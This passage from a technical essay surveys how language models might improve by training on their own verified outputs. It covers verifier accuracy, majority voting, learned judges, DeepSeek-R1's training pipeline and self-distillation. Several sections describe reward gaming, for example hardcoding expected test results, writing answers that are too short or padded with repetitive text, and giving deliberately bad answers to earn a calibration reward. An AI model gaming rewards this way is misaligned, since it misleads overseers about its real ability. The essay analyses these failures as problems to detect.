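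Such a limit needn't stop the loop if it rises as the model improves. The Erdős results suggest that the limit does rise. With the same budget, four models gained nothing from the extra computation, while Astra gained two solutions. OpenAI's newer model has since solved many more of the problems. But these models differ in far more than their starting skill, and OpenAI hasn't shown that training on reflective outputs caused the improvement.

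Some theoretical work suggests that better training would let a model think usefully for longer. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified learner whose extra reasoning helps up to a certain depth and then magnifies its remaining errors. The best depth grows without bound as the variety of tasks in pretraining approaches a critical value.

Other findings seem to show the opposite. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best reasoning length decreased as models became more capable. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), versions of the model OLMo-2-32B with more pretraining needed less reasoning to solve the same number of problems.

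These results are compatible, because a better model has less to work out on problems of a given difficulty. It can answer the easy ones immediately and use long reasoning on ones that were previously out of reach. But if developers give it the same problems in every round, the gain from amplification will shrink, even if more thinking time could still help the model on harder problems. The loop therefore needs harder problems and a verifier that can still identify good answers to them.

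## Choosing which outputs to keep

Distillation makes the next model imitate whatever its developers keep, mistakes included, so the verifier largely decides what that model learns.

Generating more data doesn't make up for poor selection. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned from their own answers. Using several times as much unfiltered data from a single model gave poor results. Results were better when the researchers trained several models separately and kept the answers that most of them agreed on.

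### The arithmetic of an imperfect filter

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's 10,000 answers are right, the verifier keeps 1,800 right answers and 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept set is right. If only 1% of the answers are right, the same verifier keeps 90 right answers and 990 wrong ones, so only 8% of the kept set is right.

| Share of outputs that are right | Right answers kept, per 10,000 outputs | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept set that is right |
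|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by nine, because the verifier accepts right answers at nine times the rate it accepts wrong ones. This ratio is convenient for comparing verifiers. A ratio of nine is plenty when the model is right half the time, but nearly useless when it is right once in a thousand attempts.

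Superhuman training data would have to come from problems that the model rarely solves. If only 1% of the model's outputs are right, a verifier would have to accept right answers at 891 times the rate it accepts wrong ones to make 90% of the kept answers right. If it accepted 90% of right answers, it could accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

Checking each answer several times would help if the checks made independent mistakes. Two checks with a ratio of nine each would give a combined ratio of 81, and three would give 729, which would make the kept set in the 1% case 88% right. But a model that misses an error once will probably miss it again. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models check their own answers in three ways. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single method raised accuracy by 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all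 three raised it by 3.7. Combining the checks helped, but far less than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. It almost never accepts a wrong proof, so it can pick out one good attempt among a million bad ones. Its reliability also doesn't change as the model improves. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all checks that run outside the model have this advantage.

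*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns from whether the proof checker Lean accepts its proofs. According to Nature Asia (2025), the system first translated mathematical statements into 80 million formal ones and then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

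A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper, the 80 million statements came from about a million problems in ordinary language, and the translator's pass@1 was 60%. Mistranslations do limited damage to training, because Lean accepts a proof only if the statement as translated is true. Some training may be wasted on trivial or odd statements, but the model doesn't learn false mathematics. Mistranslation matters much more when somebody wants an answer to the original question.

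The larger limitation is that Lean can check only what people or models can state in its language, which leaves out most of what a language model writes.

### Program tests

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They apply to far more tasks than proof checkers do, but they show only that the program works on those inputs. For example, a sorting function that drops repeated numbers will pass every test whose list has no repeats.

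Some mathematical tasks allow a similar check. The LADDER system, for example, trains on indefinite integrals. An integral may be difficult to find, but a program can check a proposed answer by comparing numerical values at a sample of points.

The Absolute Zero system creates its own programming tasks, runs code to obtain the correct results, and uses tests as its only reward, so it needs no human-written problems or solutions. This is a considerable advantage for a loop that needs new problems in every round, but it applies only to tasks a computer can run.

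Tests also allow *gaming*, in which a model's outputs score well without having the quality that the score is supposed to measure. For example, a program might pass every test by storing the expected results instead of calculating them. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a shortcut scores as well as a solution and is easier to produce, training will tend to favour the shortcut.

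### Learned judges and rubrics

When no program can check whether an output is good, developers can use a learned judge, a model that reads the output and returns a score or verdict. They may also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model writes the answers and grades them for its own training.

Judges can assess anything they can read, but they make mistakes and have biases. Chen and colleagues cite an influential early evaluation in which judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. A rubric makes a verdict easier to audit, because a person can see which criteria the judge marked as met. The judge still has to apply each criterion correctly, and telling it to check an argument for gaps won't help much if it can't find them.

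*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to make a learned judge good enough to train on. Its developers wanted to reward sound proofs, which a correct final answer doesn't guarantee, so they trained a language model to find flaws in proofs. They then rewarded a proof-writing model for finding and fixing flaws in its own work before submitting it. Because the judge can report flaws that don't exist, they added a second check, called meta-verification, to test whether the reported flaws are real.

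As the proof writer improved, its proofs became harder to judge. The developers responded by using more computation for verification, which let them label the harder proofs automatically and train the judge on those labels. The judge and the writer could then improve in turns. The process still relied on human judgment at the start. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) notes that the meta-verifier learned from people's assessments of the judge's feedback.

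Competition proofs are relatively easy to judge because experts largely agree on what counts as a gap. Research proposals are harder to judge and perhaps closer to the open-ended work that a superhuman corpus would contain. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models saw the hypothesis and the planned experiments, but not the results, and had to decide whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis. The researchers labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' scores for the full paper.

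| Prompt | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Strict (reject unless clearly strong) | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |

These averages are far below the ratio of nine in the worked example. If 20% of proposals were sound, 24% of those kept under the standard prompt would be sound. The strict prompt would raise this only to 31%, while discarding almost two-thirds of the sound proposals. Some models did better than average. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 66.4% of sound proposals and 27.8% of unsound ones, a ratio of 2.4. GPT-5.4 was one of the more discriminating models under the standard prompt but rejected everything under the strict one.

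The reviewers had seen the results, so they may have marked down reasonable plans because the experiments went badly. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. Under the standard prompt, the models still accepted an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, so these labels contain errors too. However, the benchmark left out papers with middling scores, which would have been harder to sort. A loop that relied on these models to select research ideas would keep many bad ones.

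### Agreement among the model's own samples

The simplest way to verify outputs is by vote, where developers treat the most common answer to a question as correct and train on the samples that reached it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the usual reason for expecting this to work, which is that wrong answers tend to differ from one another because there are many ways to get a question wrong and very few to get it right.

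*The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete training method based on this idea, called Crescent. It prompts a model to invent mathematical questions, removes near-duplicates, has the model answer each question many times and keeps the majority answer. Training on the resulting pairs improved the model's mathematical reasoning while preserving its general performance, even though no person or other model had supplied any questions or answers. This shows that one round can work without an outside verifier, but the improvement could be pure sharpening, because the majority answer is one the model already gives often.

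*Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also requires answers a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two good essays on the same question won't match exactly. And if most of a model's essays make the same claim, the model may just have a habit of making it.

The more serious problem is that a vote can't detect an error when the wrong answer is the most common one. He et al. show that, in the standard form of reinforcement learning, fully optimising for the most common answer multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), where β controls how strongly training holds the model near its previous behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With β at 1, the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor of about 2.7, so its share rises to about 64% and the right answer's falls to about 18%.

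| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the calculation would be the same if the 40% answer were right. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues show that it moves in the same direction as long as the majority answer doesn't change.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematical problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own answer. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. In two of the other cases the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one it changed from right to wrong.

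In the next experiment, training on any one of six problems whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The training had apparently made the model more decisive in general, which helped where its preferences were already good. A kept set with many wrong answers can therefore raise a test score, so early gains are poor evidence that the verifier is working.

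### Why confidence is a poor reward

Using a model's confidence as the reward has much the same weakness as voting. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) notes that both can reinforce mistakes, voting when the consensus is wrong and confidence rewards when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan et al., 2025) measures the error in rewards assigned by majority vote. The vote rewards every sample correctly when the most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, it rewards every sample that gave it and none of the correct ones. If 90% of samples share a wrong answer and 5% are right, 95% of the rewards are wrong. If 40% share the wrong answer and 30% are right, 70% of the rewards are wrong. The reward is therefore least accurate on questions where the model is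 most confidently mistaken.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards to find out which errors do the most damage. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Both errors weaken the training signal, but rewarding a wrong answer also pushes the model towards it. This favours strict filters, although a very strict filter may discard the few right answers to hard problems.

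One way to catch a model's confident mistakes is to pool answers from several models and look for disagreement. In one study, this improved results by 6.2% over the best method in which a model rewarded itself, and came within 3.6% of training with the correct answers. Pooling helps because different models make somewhat different mistakes. It can't do much about mistakes they all share, and models trained on similar text may share many.

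Asking a model to state its confidence gives it more ways to game the reward. Developers may want to reward both a correct answer and an honest estimate of how likely it is to be correct. But if the reward for honest estimates is too large, a model could earn it on a hard question by giving a bad answer and saying it is almost certainly wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards reduced accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions.

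### The generation–verification gap

When a model checks its own work, it can improve only if its checking adds something to its answering. Song and colleagues call the size of this advantage the *generation–verification gap*:

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier favours − accuracy of all the answers

When 20% of outputs are right, the filter from the worked example raises that share to 69% among the outputs it keeps, a gap of 49 percentage points. When only 1% are right, the gap is about 7 points. If the loop amplifies by sampling and self-checking, this gap is the quantity *a* in the loop's formula.

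Song and colleagues measured the gap for several model families by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model check each one. The results for Qwen-2 show two ways the gap can vanish.

| Size of Qwen-2 model (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
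| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia questions came from Natural Questions. A model checking the year of a battle has only the memory it used to answer, so checking adds almost nothing, whatever the model's size. The smaller models also gained nothing from checking their answers to 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A Sudoku grid should be much easier to check than to solve, but checking it still takes some reasoning. Some of the smallest models gained nothing on school mathematics either. The gain from checking therefore depends on what the model can do as well as on the task.

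Larger models generally recovered a greater share of the accuracy they were missing, which is encouraging for the loop. But Song and colleagues also tested verifiers on other models' answers and found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Each round of the loop changes both the model's answers and its ability to check them. If its errors become more plausible faster than it gets better at finding them, the gap will shrink.

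Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, make the trivia result more precise. They taught invented facts to eight models and tracked whether each model could state a fact and whether it could recognise one. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, though their ability to state facts usually caught up as training continued. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the invented ones much faster than the ability to recognise them.

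GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts: both abilities were poor for facts that appear in few documents, such as old lottery numbers, and good for widely reported ones, but they differed for facts in between. These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, who had models check their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject because they are the ones it ranked as most plausible.

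In a self-improvement loop, checking might recover facts that a model has half learned or half forgotten, but it can't supply facts the model has never encountered. Checking can also miss claims that have become outdated. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. A model that checks its own training data could therefore keep outdated claims even though it no longer makes them itself.

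The gap between judging an output and producing it can be factual, computational or aesthetic. Computational gaps arise when solving a problem requires a long search but checking the solution doesn't. Aesthetic gaps arise when someone can recognise good writing but can't produce it. Some models prefer the writing of stronger models to their own, which suggests they could select better text than they usually write. But nobody has an objective measure of whether such a preference is right, so it is hard to know when it stops being a useful guide.

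### Training the verifier

If verification limits the loop, developers could try to improve the verifier the same way they improve the model. Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification, uses the fact that a model can find a flaw in a solution more easily when it has a correct one to compare. They use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, and writes feedback on the attempt. The student is given only the problem and the attempt, and learns to produce the feedback the teacher would give. A further reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student checks solutions to new problems without a reference solution.

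In the main tests, Qwen3-8B attempted a problem, the verifier criticised the attempt, and the two continued for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan used "hard" mathematical problems, which the model solved in fewer than 20% of single attempts, and "hardest" problems, which it solved in none of 32. Training the verifier raised final accuracy on the hard problems from 20.6% to 27.4%, and roughly doubled it on the hardest, to 5.5%. Without a verifier, Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, scored 17.8% on the hard problems and 2.7% on the hardest.

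The gains on science questions were much larger:

| Qwen3-8B on science questions | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Self-trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |

These gains came from spending more computation on each question. For the self-improvement loop, it matters more whether the model can learn to answer better without that extra computation. Wu and Raghunathan used the verifier's feedback to further train a version of the model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. Its accuracy on a first attempt, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematical problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of additional training with ordinary reinforcement learning gave no gain.

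Chen and colleagues consider it unresolved whether this approach escapes the circularity of a model judging itself or only moves it elsewhere. The evidence so far favours the second view. The teacher has more information than the student only because someone has given it a reference solution. The method is valuable because it spreads that information to new problems, but someone still has to supply it.

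Even when the model trained on feedback from its own untrained checking, with no reference solutions, it still relied on an outside check, because it was rewarded for matching known correct answers. Its first-attempt accuracy on the two sets combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of feedback, the gap was larger, at 39.4% against 43.3%.

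An unsolved problem has no reference solution to give the teacher and no known answer to reward, so the loop would have to rely on the verifier generalising from solved problems to harder, unsolved ones. The tests give some evidence that it can, since the test problems were new and the original model had failed many of them, but they were similar in kind and difficulty to the training problems. Developers could also take solutions that the verifier accepts and use them as references for the next round, but any errors it had accepted would then become part of the teacher's standard. In mathematics, proof checkers can prevent this by confirming new references independently.

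### Signs of a failing verifier

When a verifier fails, its scores often keep rising while independently measured accuracy doesn't. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, an untrained verifier's scores rose with each round of revision while accuracy stagnated. He et al. trained a model on its own majority votes, and at first it matched or beat a model trained on the correct answers. Later, agreement among its samples kept rising while its accuracy on separate test problems fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the decline began after about 1,000 training steps.

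The outputs may also show how a model is gaming its reward. One confidence reward that He and colleagues tested multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each extra token lowers that product, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, and the model learned to add repetitive, predictable text. A sudden change in the length or variety of outputs is therefore worth investigating even if the scores look good.

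To detect these failures, developers need problems with known answers that are not used in selection or training, and must report the results by difficulty. Suppose half of a model's outputs are on easy problems, where 50% are right, and half are on hard ones, where 1% are right. With the filter from the worked example, 75% of all kept answers will be right, which may seem acceptable, but only 8% of the kept answers to hard problems will be right. Checking 100 of those hard-problem answers by hand would reveal this, if someone is able to check them.

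## Finetuning the model on the kept outputs

Developers must choose what the model should learn from each kept output. A solved problem can supply a final answer, the reasoning trace that led to it, a comparison with a worse attempt, or a probability for every possible next word. The choice affects whether the next model gives better quick answers or improves only when it has time to reason.

### Training targets

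Training on the final answer alone takes the least compute. Each example is a question followed by a short answer, which the model has to learn to produce without any working. This is distillation in the strict sense. It suits questions that the model can answer in a few forward passes, but no number of examples will teach it to divide one 352-digit number by another without working. On such problems, the model can only memorise the training answers and guess the rest.

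Training on the whole trace teaches the model to write out the steps, so it can learn procedures that don't fit into a single forward pass. But the model remains slow. The mathematical examples described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, averaged about 6,100 tokens each. Traces this long take more compute during training and again whenever the finished model answers. The model also learns to imitate any mistaken steps in the trace.

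When a question has no single right answer, developers can train on pairs of answers to it, one preferred and one rejected. They can train the model directly to widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities, or first use the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores outputs during reinforcement learning. A model can learn what to avoid from pairs, which it can't do from good examples alone. However, each pair requires two outputs and a comparison, and provides only a ranking, so if both essays in a pair are poor, the model learns to write like the less poor one. For one of its reward models, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare the two answers in each pair four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

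The last target is a teacher's probabilities. A trace contains only one word at each point, but the teacher that wrote it might have given that word a probability of 50% and another word 40%. A student that learns to match all these probabilities gets much more information from each example. The teacher can be a larger model or the same model shown something extra, such as a worked solution. Somebody has to supply the extra material, and the teacher has to process every attempt the student learns from.

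### What filtering can and can't change

Suppose developers sample many answers to one problem, discard those that the verifier rejects and finetune the model on the rest. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and a(y) the chance that the verifier accepts it. The share of y in the kept set is then

q(y) = p(y) × a(y) / A

where A is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, which is the sum of p(y) × a(y) over every answer. Finetuning tries to make the kept answers as likely as possible, so it maximises

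Σ q(y) log p_new(y)

This sum has the same form as the one in AlphaGo Zero's training target. It is largest when the new probabilities equal the shares in the kept set, so if training succeeds completely, p_new(y) = q(y). Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times its chance of acceptance.

Suppose a problem has three candidate answers: a wrong one, an ordinary right one, and a better one that the model never gives. As before, the verifier accepts the wrong answer 10% of the time and the ordinary right answer 90% of the time. It would always accept the better answer.

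| Answer | Old probability | Chance of acceptance | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | 31% |
| Right | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 69% |
| Better | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The better answer's probability stays at zero because the answer never enters the kept set. If the model gave that answer one time in a million, finetuning would raise the rate to only about four in a million, because no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/A, which is 3.8 in this example. That figure assumes an unlimited number of samples, and a set of 10,000 would almost certainly not contain the answer. A verifier that accepted only the better answer could raise its probability from one in a million to 1, but only if developers drew enough samples to find it.

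The rule also applies to reasoning traces. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts right answers at the same rate whether the reasoning behind them is sound or faulty, so training doesn't change the ratio of sound to faulty reasoning among them. If a quarter of a model's right answers come from faulty reasoning before training, a quarter still will after training.

However, the rule treats each problem separately. A network uses the same weights for every problem, so a method it learns on one problem may lead it to an answer it had never produced on another. Filtering alone only sharpens, and going further requires this kind of generalisation or new information from outside the model.

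### The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a well-documented example of a large model trained on filtered traces. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning without finetuning it on worked examples beforehand.

The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the final answers to math problems and ran code against tests. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing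 from the question, as in filtered finetuning.

Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs often mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek collected several thousand of its correct traces, had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style, and finetuned the base model on the rewritten traces. DeepSeek then did a second run of reinforcement learning.

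DeepSeek then built its main training set from that model's outputs. It sampled several traces for each problem, kept the ones with correct answers and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation. Of the 804,745 samples, 395,285 were mathematics, 211,129 were code and only about 20,500 were science and logic. DeepSeek finetuned the original base model on this set and finished with more reinforcement learning, which now also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

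| Stage | Starting point | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | Base model | 77.9% |
| Finetuning on several thousand rewritten traces | Base model | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Previous stage | 74.0% |
| Finetuning on 804,745 samples | Base model | 78.1% |
| R1: final reinforcement learning | Previous stage | 79.8% |

DeepSeek describes the 59.0% as a partial loss compared with R1-Zero and attributes it to the small number of rewritten traces. But that stage started again from the base model, which had scored 15.6%, so a few thousand examples recovered about 70% of R1-Zero's gain. The base model finetuned on the larger set scored 78.1%, slightly more than the 74.0% of the model that had written the reasoning traces, so by this measure distillation kept the entire gain.

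These scores come from models that reason at length, though. On one set of competition problems, R1 used about ten times as many tokens per answer as GPT-4o, which averaged 711. DeepSeek's results show that a model can learn a way of reasoning from text written by another, but not that the newly trained model can give equally good answers quickly, which the reflective loop requires.

DeepSeek also finetuned six smaller models on the 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

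| Qwen2.5-32B trained by | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Finetuning on R1's samples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Training on the larger model's traces improved the smaller model far more than training on its own attempts. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these traces reached 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The method takes little compute, but every student scored below its teacher on AIME, so it spreads an ability that already exists. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

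DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaGo Zero more closely. It used Monte Carlo tree search to find answers, then trained both the model and its judge of partial solutions on the results. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations to keep the search manageable, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre ones. Training a judge accurate enough to guide each step was also hard. The search could improve answers while it ran, but DeepSeek didn't manage to use it to improve the model over repeated rounds.

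### Learning from a better-informed copy

A student trained on finished traces learns only from situations the teacher reached. If it makes an early mistake when working alone, it may have to continue from a partial solution unlike any in its training data. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by training the student on its own attempts. The teacher gives its probabilities for each next token in an attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical reports for three later models, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4, among recent work on this method.

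Such a teacher is usually a stronger model, which the developers of the strongest model don't have. *On-policy self-distillation* replaces it with a copy of the student that sees extra information, or a hint, such as a reference solution. *VASPO* (2026) gives the standard quantity that training makes small:

(1/T) Σ D(q_t ‖ p_t)

T is the number of tokens in the student's attempt. At token t, p_t is the student's set of probabilities for what comes next, and q_t is the set the same model gives when it also sees the hint. D measures how far apart p_t and q_t are and is zero when they match. Training changes only the student's side.

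Suppose the student has written "so the remainder is" and gives "7" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 10%. If the same model is shown a worked solution, it might give "4" a probability of 90%. Training then moves the student towards "4" at that point in the text, whereas a reward for the final answer would show only that something in the attempt was wrong. The filtering rule doesn't apply because the target is no longer the student's old probability times a chance of acceptance. A good enough hint can make a very unlikely step likely. But the new information comes from the hint, just as it came from the reference solutions in Wu and Raghunathan's verifier training.

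Without outside help, the model would have to generate its own hints. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists several sources that researchers have tried, including the model's own traces and solutions chosen by majority vote. Hints generated this way can contain mistakes the model is confident about.

More informative hints aren't always better. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, describes a comparison of five options in which hints that named each step without carrying it out led to a score of 71.3, against 63.0 with no hint. It also reports that when a model is given a full reference solution, its probabilities change at every token, including tokens that were already correct. But a hint can contain too little. In a base-9 arithmetic task from *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), when the teacher was given only the final result, it had to write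 the working itself, and both teacher and student used base 9 in less than 4% of cases.

A student also can't fully match a teacher that knows more. For example, two problems may look alike to the student but have the answers 12 and 15. A teacher that sees the answers can write each one confidently, but the student must either stay uncertain or memorise which answer goes with which problem. *DemoPSD* (2026) cites a proof that this gap between student and teacher remains however large the network is. Early in training, the student learns mostly from the useful part of the teacher's signal, and scores rise quickly. Later, it increasingly learns direct links between training problems and their answers, which researchers call *leakage* of the hint.

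To keep the teacher from controlling what the student learns, *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proposes using a verifier to determine whether an attempt should become more or less likely. The gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities affects only how much each token counts.

### Training on reflection over failures

A failed attempt is a bad example to imitate, but it can still contain useful information. An error message may reveal a rule the model hadn't learned, and a model that identifies its mistake may do better on the next attempt. The difficulty is training this information into the weights, so that the model no longer needs it in its context.

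Zhang and colleagues' method, *reflection-enhanced self-distillation*, does this by improving the teacher's hints. After a failure, the model reads the feedback and writes an explanation of why it failed and how to correct the mistake. It adds lessons that might apply elsewhere to a shared playbook and later removes entries that prove misleading. The teacher sees the explanation, the playbook, the failed attempt and any earlier successful solution. The student, which sees only the task, learns from the teacher's probabilities.

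In one example, the model had to write a program in an unfamiliar language that accepts any tape of coloured symbols containing the sequence BRBR. The first attempt referred to a state that didn't exist, and the lesson was to declare every state. The second passed 84% of the tests but rejected tapes that began with some other symbol. The third fixed that error but looped endlessly on empty tapes, so it passed 96%. The fourth passed every test.

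Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They compared it with two versions of self-distillation that gave the teacher raw feedback without explanations.

| Share of test problems fully solved | Starting model | Better baseline | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape programs | 0.38% | 0.95% | 35.80% |
| Bouncing-object simulations, easy | 0.00% | 1.00% | 4.25% |
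| Bouncing-object simulations, medium | 1.00% | 2.00% | 7.25% |
| Labelling financial documents | 39.28% | 50.25% | 53.66% |

The gain on the tape task was much larger than the others. The language was new to the model and had a small set of rules that the feedback could reveal, so a few lessons would help with almost every problem. Removing the written explanations reduced the average share of tests passed on this task from 77.0% to 51.4%, and removing the playbook reduced it to 60.7%. The gains were only a few percentage points on simulating bouncing objects, which takes more than knowing a few rules.

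The method also became unstable later in training, with performance on the easy simulations declining after about 60 steps. The table reports each method's best checkpoint, chosen using the same scores, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. The method improved faster than GRPO at first, even though it made one attempt per problem and GRPO made eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest using reflection to get past the stage where the model almost never succeeds, then switching to GRPO.

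*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only to explain its decisions. The model attempts a software problem, sees the outcome, and writes about an important decision it made, the evidence for or against that decision, and when the lesson would apply again. Finetuning then raises the probability of this explanation. The model's actions appear as context, but it isn't trained to repeat them. Later attempts don't include the explanations.

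Even so, the model became better at acting. Qwen3.5-4B started at 44.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and reached 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it started at 23.9% and reached 25.3% with GRPO. Light and colleagues give two different figures for their own method on that benchmark, 26.8% and 29.0%. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 58.8% of the Verified problems after 20 updates, compared with 55.8% with GRPO.

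The gain over the starting model is better supported than the advantage over GRPO. The method scored 49.2% and GRPO 48.0%, a difference of only six problems out of 500, and chance alone typically moves a score on a test of that size by about two percentage points. The time saving is clearer, since the method completed 40 updates in 4.3 hours while GRPO took 8.3.

Light and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier, but they used outcomes to choose the 767 training problems, keeping only those the starting model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The model reached the same 49.2% when it wrote its explanations without the final test verdict, probably because it had run its own tests along the way. Light and colleagues also note that progress levelled off after about 20 updates, perhaps because the explanations had become repetitive.

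They then trained on single problems that the original model had failed in all of 64 attempts. Success rates reached 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. These results are consistent with the rule that a success rate of zero stays zero, because 64 failures don't prove that the original rate was zero. A model with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about 12% of the time. The training may have made a rare solution more common, or it may have changed very little. On a third problem, which the original model had solved twice in 64 attempts, the rate rose to 12%, so the method can make rare successes more common.

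### Searches that don't distil

A model finetuned on traces that fully record a successful method may still fail to learn it. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle, turned their steps into written traces and finetuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. The model learned to solve nearly every puzzle in four simple tasks, including Roman numerals and unit conversion. It did not do so for a type of cryptarithm in which symbols stand for digits and the solver has to work out both the digits and the arithmetic operations.

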